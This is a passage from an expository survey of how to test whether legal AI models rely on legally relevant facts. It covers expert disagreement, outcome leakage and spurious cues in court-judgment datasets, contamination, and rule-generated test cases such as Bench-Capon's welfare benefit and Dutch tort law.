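3. The company replies that bribery and deception are both improper means, so one can stand in for the other. It adds that the owner in NoMeasures had taken no security measures.

A test of whether a model relies on legally relevant evidence can use a catalogue that lists the facts that count, which side each one favours and why. For example, according to *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), disclosing a trade secret in negotiations favours the defendant because the owner "gave his property away". Facts outside the catalogue, such as the companies' names, should not affect the model's decision.

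Someone still has to read the story and decide which factors are present. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026), which looks for signs of these factors inside a model (the subject of a later section), gives two factors that are easy to confuse. One applies if people could discover the secret by taking the product apart, and the other if the defendant did so. CATO's factors also lose information about degree. HYPO counted the outsiders who knew the secret, whereas CATO records only that some did.

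Arranging the factors also involves choices. The scheme Bench-Capon adapted counted security measures only as evidence that information is secret. He also counts them as evidence that it is valuable, because this fits a decision about the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. He warns that the analysis is his own and that nobody should rely on it in court. Catalogues are also narrow. *Computer-Assisted Creation of Boolean Search Rules for Text Classification* (2021) describes 172 cases about the misuse of trade secrets, which legal experts labelled with the 26 factors. A tester examining negligence or asylum claims would need another catalogue.

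### Grading rubrics

A rubric lists the points a good answer must contain, as in Legal Research Bench. Rubrics suit open-ended questions that have no single correct passage or formal rule. But a model gets no credit for a sound argument that the rubric's author did not foresee. It also gets credit for naming the right facts even if other facts produced its answer. A later section examines what rubric scores can establish about stated reasons.

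Writing a usable rubric takes several attempts. Four legal experts drafted the one that Namazov and colleagues used to grade highlighted passages. They labelled cases separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the instructions, covering twelve decisions in all. They had to define, for example, when a passage "supports" a finding of violation and when it is only relevant to one. The researchers eventually graded all the passages from a case together instead of one by one, because a single passage contained too little information about the outcome.

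### Do hard cases have right answers?

Better instructions can reduce disagreement, but legal philosophers dispute whether anything could remove it. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart argued that legal rules have an *open texture*. A general term has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of cases where it is unclear whether the term applies. A rule banning vehicles from a park clearly covers a car, but it may or may not cover an electric scooter. Hart thought that judges have to choose in such cases, and the choice affects which facts count. The scooter's speed matters if the ban is meant to prevent injuries, and its quiet motor matters if the ban is meant to keep the park peaceful.

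In works from the 1960s to the 1980s, Ronald Dworkin argued that law contains principles as well as rules, such as the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong, and that judges must apply these principles when the rules don't settle a case. He imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited time and ability, who looks for the interpretation that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. On this view, hard cases generally have right answers, even if lawyers cannot agree on them.

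Critics reply that the law is often indeterminate. Members of the critical legal studies movement, which began in the United States in the 1970s, argued that legal materials contain conflicting principles that can support opposite results. Hercules would then have to choose between the principles, and his choice would depend on his politics.

The dispute affects how a tester should treat two experts who mark different facts as relevant. If Dworkin is right, at least one of them has usually made a mistake, and it makes sense to ask an arbiter who is right. If Hart is right, both may have read the law correctly in a penumbral case, and the arbiter is making a choice that the law leaves open. If the critics are right, this happens in a great many cases. Dworkin's position is the most convenient for a tester, but it helps less in practice than it seems to, because a benchmark needs an answer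 key and he did not claim that anyone could prove the right answer to everyone's satisfaction.

Floro and colleagues connect Hart's idea to their own results. Among pairs with a final answer of no, their best system gave false positives on 14.3% of those the first two experts had disagreed on and 8.4% of those they had agreed on. These rates are a fairer comparison than the raw counts, because the disputed pairs, a third of the total, accounted for 45 of the 66 false positives but also for more than half of the pairs with a final answer of no. The researchers accept that they cannot tell whether the difference in rates comes from legal ambiguity or from something they did not measure.

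### Rules, standards and reasonable people

Open texture causes less trouble for a *rule*, which fixes the outcome by stated conditions, than for a *standard*, which leaves the outcome to judgment. Under a speed limit of 50 km/h, the car's speed is decisive. Whether someone drove with reasonable care may depend on the weather, the traffic, the driver's eyesight and a child standing by the road, and nobody can list every relevant fact in advance.

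Legal scholars disagree about whether "reasonable" describes how people actually behave, how they ought to behave, or a mixture of both, as Arbel (2025) explains in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*. He compared human judgments with more than 10,000 simulated ones. In one experiment, he told some sessions of a model that a safety precaution was common and others that it was rare. Both people and models gave social norms more weight than economic efficiency when they judged negligence, although textbooks often present negligence as a comparison of costs and benefits. A tester who takes the textbook as the standard would therefore say that the model relied too much on custom, while one who takes ordinary opinion as the standard would approve of its grounds.

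### One defendant's poverty

Even under settled law, whether a fact should count depends on the question. Suppose prosecutors charge a poor man with stealing a coat. His poverty is not part of the legal definition of theft. A prosecutor might suggest poverty as a motive, but most poor people do not steal, so it proves very little.

If a court convicts a poor defendant, his poverty may affect the sentence. Some judges would treat hardship as a reason for leniency, but the US federal sentencing guidelines long listed socio-economic status as irrelevant to sentencing. Sympathy for a party raises a similar dispute, which comes up again in the experiments on human judges.

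If the punishment is a fine, whether the offender's income should count depends on the country. German courts set fines in daily units. The seriousness of the offence determines the number of units, and the offender's net income determines the size of each. A man who earns €1,200 a month pays about €40 per unit, or €1,200 for a fine of 30 units. Someone who earns €6,000 a month pays €6,000 for the same offence. Under a law that sets a flat fine of €1,500, both pay the same.

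| Question | Should the defendant's income count? | If a model's answer changes with income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did he take the coat? | No | The model is wrong |
| How long should the sentence be? | Lawyers and jurisdictions differ | It depends on the standard |
| How large is the fine in Germany? | Yes | The model may be right |
| How large is the fine under a flat-sum law? | No | The model is wrong |

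A single score for "sensitivity to poverty" would be meaningless, because the reference standard has to be defined for a particular question under a particular law.

### Changes in the law and CALRK-Bench

A model also has to use the law that applied on the relevant date. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tests this with 479 questions built from Korean court decisions and legal-aid consultations. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Law professors and practitioners often know which law governs before they start on the facts. Most benchmarks supply the governing law, but Jung and colleagues wanted to test the steps that come earlier.

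In 100 questions, the model reads a summary of a judgment and a description of a change in the law. It must choose when the act and the trial would have to take place for a court to reach a similar result. For example, if the Constitutional Court strikes down a criminal provision, a case can be dismissed when the act came before that ruling and the trial comes after it. The date of the act then decides the outcome, though it may be a background detail in an ordinary case.

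Another 279 questions, based on 22 consultations, ask whether the model has all the statutory provisions it needs, and if not, which one is missing. The wrong options are provisions that courts have cited in the same cases as the right one, so they look plausible. The last 100 questions ask why courts began to decide an issue differently. The cause may be a change in social values, the text of the law, precedent or factual conditions such as technology.

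GPT-5 got 33% of the questions about time right with minimal reasoning and 63% with high reasoning effort. It did much worse when the old law still governed the case. Its score on those questions rose from 5% to 49% with high effort, compared with a rise from 60% to 77% when the new law governed. Gemini 3 Flash, with low reasoning effort, did best overall on time (77%) and on the causes of change (71%).

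More reasoning did not always help. When GPT-5 had only some of the provisions it needed, raising its reasoning effort from minimal to low reduced its accuracy from 72% to 65%. Jung and colleagues suspect that the models filled the gap with legal knowledge from their training and did not detect that provisions were missing.

These results show that models can apply the wrong version of the law, and so rely on facts that no longer count or do not count yet. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens. Developers have since released stronger models, and the researchers used GPT-5 to help filter the questions before testing GPT-5 on them, although they checked its filtering by hand. The questions are also multiple choice, so a model that answers correctly might still apply the wrong law when deciding a whole case.

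### One model, two experts

An example shows how expert disagreement affects a score. Suppose a case has 20 sentences, and Expert A marks sentences 1 to 8 while Expert B marks sentences 6 to 10. They agree on 13 of the 20, or 65%, since both marked three and neither marked ten. Expert A marks 40% of the sentences and Expert B marks 25%, so by chance they would agree on 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 55%. Their kappa is (0.65 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.22, close to the average for the two Strasbourg experts.

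Now suppose testers know exactly which sentences two models relied on. Model X used sentences 1, 2, 3, 6 and 15, and Model Y used sentences 7 to 11.

| | Agreement with Expert A (κ) | Agreement with Expert B (κ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model X | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Model Y | 0.00 | 0.73 |

Model X scores fairly well against Expert A's marks, while Model Y scores no better than chance. When the same two models are scored against Expert B's marks, Model Y does much better than Model X. A tester who had hired only one expert would have missed this reversal.

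The real differences in Xu and colleagues' study were smaller. The researchers traced six models' predictions to words in the case and compared these words with each expert's marks. Agreement (kappa) was between 0.11 and 0.12 for one expert and between 0.09 and 0.10 for the other. The models may have matched the first expert better because she marked more text. Since the experts' agreement with each other was 0.24, their disagreement explains only part of the models' low scores. Models that also received the text of the relevant article predicted outcomes better, but their agreement with the experts barely increased. All six models were small, older networks, and the method of tracing their predictions also has problems. A later section covers such methods and describes a project in which 16 experts and volunteers marked phrases.

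### Letting a model choose

Coan and Surden (2024) argue in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* that when experts disagree about which facts should count, asking a language model to decide only moves the choice somewhere else. They call this the law of conservation of judgment. Someone still has to choose the model, the wording of the question and any instructions about interpretation, and the model makes further choices that the user cannot see.

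The Third Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids quartering soldiers in private homes in peacetime without the owner's consent. ChatGPT and Claude disagreed when asked whether it also stops a state governor from moving in uninvited. ChatGPT said no because a governor is not a soldier, which made the governor's occupation decisive. Claude said yes because it took the amendment to protect homes from government intrusion more generally, so the occupation barely mattered.

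Coan and Surden also had both models decide two Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on affirmative action. Without further instructions, the models followed existing precedent in both cases. When told to use originalism, which ties the Constitution to its original meaning, they overruled the precedents. They also reversed their decisions whenever the researchers presented standard counterarguments. Two cases are a small sample, and newer models may change their decisions less readily. But the argument doesn't depend on this inconsistency, because even a perfectly consistent model would have to follow some method of interpretation.

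In human-made benchmarks too, a tester who picks an arbiter or writes a rubric is choosing between interpretations, so the resulting score may look more neutral than it is.

### Four ways to handle disagreement

One remedy is to test only settled law. LegalBench and CALRK-Bench do this, and Jung and colleagues deliberately excluded controversial interpretations. This gives a clear answer key and works well for deadlines and similar rules. But it leaves out the cases in which parties most need a judge, and a model that decides easy cases on good grounds may not do so in hard ones. It also leaves fewer test cases. The Korean Supreme Court's full bench issued only 498 decisions between 1993 and 2023, and only some of them clearly changed the law.

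Testers can instead accept any answer that a competent lawyer would defend. In the example above, Model X would then get 0.44 and Model Y 0.73, the better of each model's two scores. This avoids penalizing a model for taking a reasonable side. With enough experts, though, nearly every model will agree with at least one of them. The test also cannot detect a model that follows one school for some litigants and another school for others, since each answer is acceptable on its own.

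Scoring against the spread of expert opinion keeps more information. A sentence is worth 1 point if both experts marked it and half a point if only one did. Model X earns 2.5 points and Model Y earns 3, and the most any five sentences can earn is 4. Two experts give a very coarse scale, so the method needs many more, which is expensive. A related approach compares a model's uncertainty with split votes among Strasbourg judges. But the spread measures opinion, and a binding precedent is still binding when most experts dislike it. The spread can also reflect confusion unrelated to the law. The Strasbourg experts disagreed more when they did not know which part of article 6 was at issue, and a model would earn points for reproducing that disagreement.

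The last option is to report a separate result for each school of interpretation, such as one for lawyers who read "reasonable" as a matter of common practice and another for those who weigh costs and benefits. This is the most informative choice for standards such as reasonable care, because a court can see whether a model suits its approach. However, it doesn't produce the single ranking that buyers and developers want. Testers would also have to define the schools and recruit experts from each, although many lawyers use more than one method and some would reject any label.

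## Misleading cues in legal datasets

Even when lawyers agree about which facts should count, a model can learn to rely on spurious cues in the cases that researchers collect to train and test it. The cue in the benefits office example came from the post room, but in real legal datasets it often comes from the court, because most researchers take their descriptions of cases from the judgments.

### Facts written after the decision

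Many judgments have a separate section for the facts, which is public, has a regular format and does not state the ruling. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021), a collection of Swiss decisions, uses this section because it is the part most like a description that someone could have without the judgment. It leaves out the court's legal considerations. Court clerks estimated that, outside criminal law, the considerations take 85% of the drafting time and the facts only 10%, so a model that required the considerations as input could be used only after most of the work was done.

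A judgment's facts section is a product of the decision. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, explain that the parties usually give competing accounts and revise them in response to each other, and witnesses may say something new at the hearing. The court then decides which account to believe and reports only the facts that bear on the rules it considers relevant. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) adds that judges usually finalise the facts only when they reach judgment, so nobody could use those facts to predict it.

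Suppose an employee claims that her manager fired her for complaining about safety, and the manager says it was for lateness. If the facts section lists eleven late arrivals but no complaint, the tribunal has probably rejected her account. A model can learn to recognise such passages even though they contain no outcome words like "dismissed" or "succeeds".

Removing the outcome from a judge's summary of a case removes the plainest cues, but the judge's selection and emphasis remain. Some researchers think that removing the outcome is enough. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), a collection of UK Employment Tribunal cases, calls its task "prediction" because it deliberately omits explicit information about the result. The models receive only facts and claims, as judges summarised them from the parties' statements.

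### Identifying, categorising and forecasting

*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2023) separates three tasks that researchers often call prediction. Outcome identification means finding the verdict in the full text of a judgment. Outcome-based judgement categorisation means sorting decided cases by their results, using text published with the judgment but excluding the verdict. Outcome forecasting means predicting a result from material that exists before the court decides.

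Few studies test whether a model can forecast a court's decision, which is what a lawyer advising a client needs. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023 and found that only 12 (7%) used data suitable for forecasting. In their view, training on old judgments is acceptable as long as the test uses documents that were available before the decision.

The choice of documents strongly affects scores. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the best model in one comparison had an F1 score of 0.92 with facts from final judgments and 0.64 with facts the court published soon after receiving the application. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Wording that leaks the outcome may not explain the whole gap, because early documents may also lack information that later influenced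 the court (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026, *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*).

A model can genuinely forecast a court's decision and still rely on legally irrelevant evidence. Medvedeva and McBride report that models predicting US Supreme Court decisions reached about 70% accuracy with variables coded by experts, and that one project reached up to 79% after adding data such as weather and news trends. Weather data may help predict a ruling, but a judge could not reasonably base a decision on the weather. Using only documents that predate the decision therefore removes one source of spurious cues but leaves others.

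### Phrases that give the result away

Documents from before the decision are often unavailable, so Watson and colleagues tried to measure and remove the leakage in judgments. They used 33,158 claims from Employment Tribunal decisions. The models read a short summary of the facts and a description of one claim, such as age discrimination, and classified the result as a win, a loss or something else. The summaries were meant to omit statements of the outcome, but annotators found language that revealed it, openly or by implication, in 289 of the 1,128 test claims (26%).

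The best model was a simple one that gave a weight to each of 5,000 three-word phrases. Watson and colleagues asked DeepSeek, a large language model, which of these phrases revealed the result, and it picked 200, including "respondents failed to". They then ran three experiments with the phrases. The scores below are macro-F1 (the average F1 across the three possible results) multiplied by 100.

| Condition | Macro-F1 |
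| --- | --- |
| Original model, all phrases | 62.3 |
| Trained on the 200 revealing phrases alone | 56.1 |
| Original model, with the 200 phrases removed from the test cases | 60.9 |
| Retrained after removing the 200 phrases | 61.6 |
| Law PhD students with the same summaries | about 51 |

Predictions based on the revealing phrases alone were enough to outperform the students, who specialised in employment law, so the original model's better performance is poor evidence of legal skill. But removing the phrases before training lowered performance by less than one point, and Watson and colleagues conclude that cleaned judgments still contain useful information.

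That conclusion depends on DeepSeek having picked the right phrases. In a blind check of 30 of them, a law professor agreed with its yes-or-no classification 53% of the time and a doctoral candidate 67%. The two reviewers agreed with each other 73% of the time. One influential phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid wages. A model that relied on it may have learned that such claims often succeed, which a lawyer could know before the hearing. DeepSeek probably also missed some revealing phrases, which the retrained model could still use. The 61.6 is therefore best read as an upper limit on how well the model could do with clean text.

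### Counting a single cue

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) defined three measures of how much a single word helps a model. The dataset contained everyday arguments rather than legal ones, such as that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. For each argument, the model had to pick which of two further statements made the reason support the claim. In this example, the right statement was that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one was that they all do.

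For a word *k* in a set of *n* questions:

- *Applicability* (α) is the number of questions in which *k* appears in one option but not in the other.
- *Productivity* (π) is the share of those questions in which the option containing *k* is correct.
- *Coverage* (ξ) is α / *n*, the share of all questions to which the cue applies.

Suppose a test has 20 questions. The word "not" appears in exactly one option in 12 of them, and that option is correct in 9. Then α = 12, π = 9/12 = 0.75 and ξ = 12/20 = 0.60. A model that picks the option with "not" whenever it can, and guesses on the other eight questions, will get about 9 + 4 = 13 right, or 65%. In general, its expected accuracy with two options is

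πξ + (1 − ξ)/2

A word with a productivity of 0.5 gives no help, however common it is.

In Niven and Kao's data, "not" had a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64, so by this formula, using it would raise accuracy from 50% to about 57%. BERT, a language model released in 2018, reached 77% in its best run, three percentage points below untrained people. BERT could not have reached that score using "not" alone, but Niven and Kao found many other productive words.

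Case files have no paired options, but testers can adapt the measures by counting the files that contain the word. In the benefits office's old files, "reminder" had a productivity of 450/500 = 0.90 and a coverage of 500/1,000 = 0.50 as a cue for refusal. With the new letters, its coverage rose to 0.60, but its productivity fell to 0.50.

These counts show that a cue is available, but not that a model relies on it or that it is spurious. A filing date after the deadline has a productivity of 1 in the same files because the law requires refusal, so a reference standard is needed to distinguish it from "reminder".

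### Taking away the question

In a *partial-input test*, researchers remove something the model should need, such as the question or the facts. If the model still scores well, it must be using something else. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on only the two answer options, without the claim or the reason, its best score was 71%, only six points lower than with the whole argument. They then added a copy of each question with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that every word in the options occurred equally often in right and wrong answers. On the new set, BERT's best score was 53% and its average was 50%.

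Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, ran the test on the published questions that Ukraine's judicial qualification commission uses to examine candidates for appellate courts. Of these, 11,990 have four options each. Given only the options, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 38.3% right, against 25% by chance. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions" and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first uses the wording of the Civil Code, so a model that has learned that wording can choose between them without seeing the question.

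Ovcharov then tried to repair the exam. He showed Haiku the options of each question eight times in random order and dropped the questions that it answered correctly at least five times. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128, but GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the selection, still scored 51.5%. He tested eighteen other models on the cleaned set and subtracted the effect of their preference for certain answer positions, a sensitivity to exam format that the section on changing one fact takes up. Four models did clearly better than chance:

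| Model | Accuracy above chance without the question (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1 |

The other fourteen were within 3.1 points of chance. A dataset may therefore contain misleading cues that a stronger model can use even if a weaker one cannot.

The format of the options strongly affects the scores. The same test on LEXam, a benchmark made from law exams, produced scores at chance. Its four-option questions have answers such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the statements in the question.

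Recognising the wording of the Civil Code is a kind of legal knowledge, so this cue is more relevant to law than a reminder letter is. But it can make an exam score overstate how well a model applies the law to the question. The test also has limits. GPT-5.6 may well use the question when given one, and a model that fails without the question may still rely on a spurious combination of a word in the question and a word in the answer, as BERT did when Niven and Kao trained it on their mirrored arguments.

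### Deconfounding Strasbourg cases

Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, went further and tried to stop a model from using cues that an expert had rejected. Strictly, a *confounder* is something that affects both the text and the outcome, creating a misleading link between them, but the paper also uses the term for other spurious cues.

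Santosh and colleagues began with a dataset of about 11,000 statements of facts, from which a model predicts whether the court found any violation. The training cases contain 3,551 violations and 3,549 supposed non-violations. They counted 2,608 inadmissible applications among the supposed non-violations, somewhat fewer than the later study by Namazov and colleagues implies. In inadmissible cases, the facts almost always open with a stock sentence naming the applicant and the applicant's lawyer. Other judgments give this information in an earlier section that the dataset leaves out.

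The word "represented" appears in 68% of the non-violation cases (roughly 2,413) and only 17% of the violation cases (roughly 604). As a cue for non-violation, it has a productivity of 0.80, meaning that 80% of the cases containing the word are non-violations, and a coverage of 0.42, meaning that the word appears in 42% of all cases. A rule that answered "no violation" whenever the word appeared, and "violation" otherwise, would be right in about 75% of the training cases. The researchers' full network had a macro-F1 of 81 on the test cases.

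Paragraph numbers were also a cue. In admissible cases, the facts follow the earlier section, so the first paragraph number in the facts averages 6.1 in violation cases and 1.8 in the others. Deleting these numbers from the test cases without retraining the network lowered its score from 81 to 51.

Their method for removing such cues had four steps:

1. They trained small decision trees, which ask at most three yes-or-no questions in a row, to predict the outcome from single words. They removed the words that the trees used, trained new trees and repeated the process.
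2. A specialist in the court's law sorted the resulting words into legally meaningful and spurious ones. For this dataset she rejected eight, including "represented", "national" and "lawyer". This took her much less time than marking up whole cases.
3. They deleted the paragraph numbers and attached extra classifiers, called discriminators, to the network. From the network's internal representation of a case, one discriminator predicted which state was the respondent, another the length of the text, and a third which spurious words it contained.
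4. They trained the network to predict the outcome while making the discriminators fail. This is *adversarial training*.

In the last step, the main network minimises

*L*(outcome) − Σ λₖ *L*(distractor *k*)

Here *L* is the prediction error and λₖ is the weight on distractor *k*. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the network toward representations from which the discriminators predict badly. Each discriminator is meanwhile trained to reduce its own error, so the network cannot succeed merely because a discriminator is weak.

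Santosh and colleagues used a second dataset for three more tasks, which contains only admissible cases and has another kind of cue. Applicants invoked article 6, the right to a fair trial, in 60% of its training cases, and the court found a violation in 85% of those. A model can therefore do well by recognising a complaint about a trial and answering "violation", without considering whether the trial was fair. To reduce this effect, in one task they gave the model the list of articles the applicant invoked.

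To measure agreement with experts, the researchers used an attribution method (explained in a later section) to rank the paragraphs by their effect on the prediction. If an expert had marked five paragraphs, they calculated what percentage of the five top-ranked paragraphs the expert had also marked.

| Task | Macro-F1, before and after | Agreement of random paragraphs | Agreement, before and after |
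| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any violation | 81.2, 81.5 | 28.2 | 29.7, 34.5 |
| Articles invoked | 68.4, 66.8 | 36.7 | 39.1, 44.8 |
| Articles violated | 58.8, 58.1 | 36.7 | 40.1, 46.0 |
| Articles violated, given those invoked | 68.2, 69.3 | 36.7 | 41.4, 44.9 |

Before the treatment, the first model chose paragraphs hardly better than chance, although its macro-F1 was above 80. Afterwards, agreement rose by about four to six points on each task, while the outcome scores changed by less than two points in either direction. The model could evidently predict almost as well without the cues it had been using.

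The improvement is modest and the samples are small, with 25 test cases for the first task and 50 for each of the others. More than half of the top paragraphs were still ones the expert had not marked. Santosh and colleagues suspect that the network partly switched to other spurious cues that the method had missed. The list of cues also reflects one lawyer's opinion. For one task she rejected "religious" because the word alone does not indicate the content of a legal norm, but another lawyer might keep it as a sign that religious freedom is at issue.

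### Legal-BERT and the square bracket

Some cues are tokens with no meaning. *Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested Legal-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal texts, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In one example, a change to the token "[" switched the model's prediction from no violation to violations of articles 5, 9, 10, 11 and 14, which cover matters as different as detention, religion and free expression. In another, hiding the word "the" added article 5 to a prediction that had named only article 3.

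The examples show that a punctuation mark can decide an outcome, but such reversals seem to have been rare for Legal-BERT. It changed 0.18% of its predictions of violated articles when Chen and colleagues masked punctuation marks in the test cases, and 0.34% when they masked single words. They also state that irrelevant changes altered at least 14.40% of Legal-BERT's judgments, but their detailed results do not support that figure. Longformer, a network designed for long documents, was much less stable and changed 18% of its predictions when they masked single words.

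Chen and colleagues also found that punctuation and words like "the" dominated the 5% of words that mattered most to Legal-BERT. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because those are also the most frequent words in the cases and would make up much of any list of top-ranked words.

### Newer models and remembered cases

BERT, Legal-BERT and Longformer are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers trained them on thousands of labelled cases from a single dataset, so they could learn its quirks. A current model that only follows an instruction has had no such training, so there is little reason to expect it to associate "represented" with non-violation. But it can still interpret a phrase like "claimant failed to", and Ovcharov's results suggest that more capable models extract more from subtle cues.

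Watson and colleagues tested DeepSeek on the tribunal claims without training it on them. Its macro-F1 was 47 with no examples and 54 with five, compared with 62 for the simple phrase model. The lower scores may mean that DeepSeek relied less on the dataset's quirks, or only that it had not learned how often each kind of claim succeeds.

Newer models also face *training-data contamination*, a problem that small networks largely avoided. Developers train the newer models on enormous amounts of public text, which may include the judgments in a test. A model trained on a judgment can give the right outcome from memory, regardless of the facts it is given. The risk is obvious for Strasbourg cases, which are in a public database under the applicants' real names. Watson and colleagues warn that commentary and later judgments can also reveal a result, even if the original decision was not in the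 training data.

Another partial-input test checks for memory by giving the model only a case's name and date and asking who won. Correct answers would suggest that the model remembers the case, but wrong answers would not rule this out, because distinctive facts may be enough to trigger recall. Ovcharov looked for signs that the models remembered the Ukrainian exam, which had been public since 2024, and found none that explained their scores when the questions were withheld. The models may have remembered the Civil Code, as a good candidate would, but remembering a statute helps a model apply the law, whereas remembering the result of the test case lets it answer without using the facts.

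Testers can use judgments issued after a model's training data ends, but those judgments may enter the training data of the next model. Testers can also write cases that no court has decided and choose the rule that determines each outcome.

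## Test cases built from a known rule

When testers choose the rule, they know which facts should count in every case. They can also generate a set of cases in which a single condition decides the outcome. A model that never learned that condition will do badly on this set, even if it does well on ordinary cases.

### A benefit with six conditions

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a welfare benefit that pays pensioners' expenses for visiting a spouse in hospital. A claimant qualifies only by meeting six conditions:

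1. The claimant is at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is within 50 miles for an in-patient, or further away for an out-patient.

Bench-Capon's program generated 2,400 claims, each with 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. Half of the claims qualified. He designed the other 1,200 to fail, 200 on each of the six conditions, and the program filled in their remaining details at random. He then trained three small neural networks, which received the facts as numbers, not text. On 2,000 new claims of the same kind, they scored between 98.75% and 99.25%.

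To test the age condition, Bench-Capon kept the other five conditions satisfied and varied the claimant's age from 0 to 100. Two of the networks approved the claim at every age. The third took some account of age but approved claimants who were far too young, and it separated the qualifying ages for men and women by 15 years instead of five. All three networks ignored the distance condition.

They could still score about 99% because a claim that fails one condition usually fails another too. Suppose random details satisfy any given condition half the time. A network that knows *k* of the six conditions, and assumes that the rest are satisfied, wrongly approves a claim only if the claim happens to pass all *k*. The expected number of wrong approvals is

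200 × (6 − *k*) / 2ᵏ

With one known condition, the network makes 500 errors. With four, it makes only 25 errors in 2,400 claims, an accuracy of about 99%.

On a test in which each failing claim failed only one condition, the networks scored between 72% and 77%. If half the claims in such a test qualify, a network that applies four conditions perfectly and ignores two should score 83%. The networks had therefore probably not fully learned the other four conditions either.

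Bench-Capon then retrained the networks on failing claims that each broke only one condition. One network never got much above 80%, but the other two reached about 98% on claims with a single failure. They also handled age better. One now had the correct five-year gap between the sexes, although it approved women from 45 and men from 50. Their scores on the original test hardly changed, so that test could not have shown the improvement.

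Bench-Capon needed to know the six conditions to build the better training set. A developer who hopes a network will discover the law from past decisions would not know them. Real claims may resemble the better set anyway, because people who fail several conditions might not apply. Bench-Capon points out that this assumes claimants understand the conditions.

### The same experiment with more data

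In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021), Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the experiment with modern software and up to 50,000 training claims. They give the full results in a longer 2022 paper with the same main title. The table shows the average accuracy (%) of their simplest network over 50 runs.

| Training claims | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
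| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,400, other details random | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000, other details random | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 2,400, one failure each | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000, one failure each | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

Half the claims in the distance test qualify, so a network that always approves scores 50%. The network trained on 2,400 well-chosen claims did better on the age and distance tests than the one trained on 50,000 ordinary claims, but it scored lower on the ordinary test, at 96.1% compared with 99.8%. A developer choosing by the ordinary test score would therefore have picked the network that applied the age and distance rules less accurately.

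Steging and colleagues also tried a simpler benefit with only the age and distance conditions. The networks learned both, averaging nearly 98% or more on the two dedicated tests. A claim that failed one condition could now fail at most one other, so the networks could not rely on other failures as often. Removing the 52 irrelevant facts may also have helped.

### Dutch tort law

The 2021 study also used a real rule, from articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch Civil Code. In the researchers' formula, a person has a duty to repair damage if, and only if, all of the following are true:

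- There is damage.
- The person's act caused it.
- The act was unlawful. It broke an unwritten rule of proper conduct, or it violated a right or a statutory duty without justification.
- The act is imputable to the person, through fault, by law or by common opinion.
- If the act violated a statutory duty, the purpose of that duty was to prevent this kind of damage.

The formula uses ten yes-or-no features: damage, causation, three kinds of unlawfulness, three grounds of imputability, justification and the purpose of the duty. These allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, and the person is liable in 112 of them.

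Steging and colleagues built a dedicated test set for each of two conditions for liability. In the unlawfulness set, every other condition is satisfied, so the outcome depends only on whether the act was unlawful. The person is liable in 112 of its 168 cases. In the imputability set, the outcome depends only on whether the act is imputable to the person. The three grounds of imputability have eight combinations, and the act fails to be imputable only when all three are absent. The person is therefore liable in 112 of the set's 128 cases and not liable in the other 16.

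The researchers trained some networks on 500 cases, half of them liable. These networks scored between 98% and 99% on new samples of the same kind, and between 91% and 94% on the imputability set. A program that answered "liable" every time would score only slightly less on the imputability set, at 112/128 = 87.5%.

A better measure is the networks' output on the 16 non-imputable cases, where the correct output is 0. Steging and colleagues report a mean output of 0.875 for the network with three hidden layers. They take this to mean that the network wrongly found liability in 87.5% of these cases, and conclude that the networks largely ignored imputability.

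The reported accuracy does not quite match that figure. Fourteen errors in the 16 cases, and none elsewhere, would give an accuracy of 114/128, or 89.1%, but the reported accuracy for this network is 91.45%, which corresponds to about 11 errors. The unlawfulness results are also inconsistent. A mean output of 0.018 on the 56 lawful cases suggests one error and an accuracy of 99.4%, but the reported accuracy is 93.0%. Since 0.018 is about 1/56 and 0.875 is 14/16, the mean outputs may come from a single run rather than the average of 50. Even if the accuracy figure is correct, the network found liability in about two thirds of the cases where the act was not imputable.

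The training sample probably explains much of this failure. It contained 362 of the 1,024 possible cases (35.35%), a number consistent with all 112 liable cases plus 250 of the 912 others. On average, such a sample includes only about four of the 16 cases that fail on imputability alone. Networks trained on 5,000 cases, which in effect covered every possibility, all scored at least 99.5% on every test. The networks could therefore represent the rule, but the smaller sample had few cases that penalized learning only part of it.

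From these experiments, Steging and colleagues derive a method with three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy, and continue if it is high enough.
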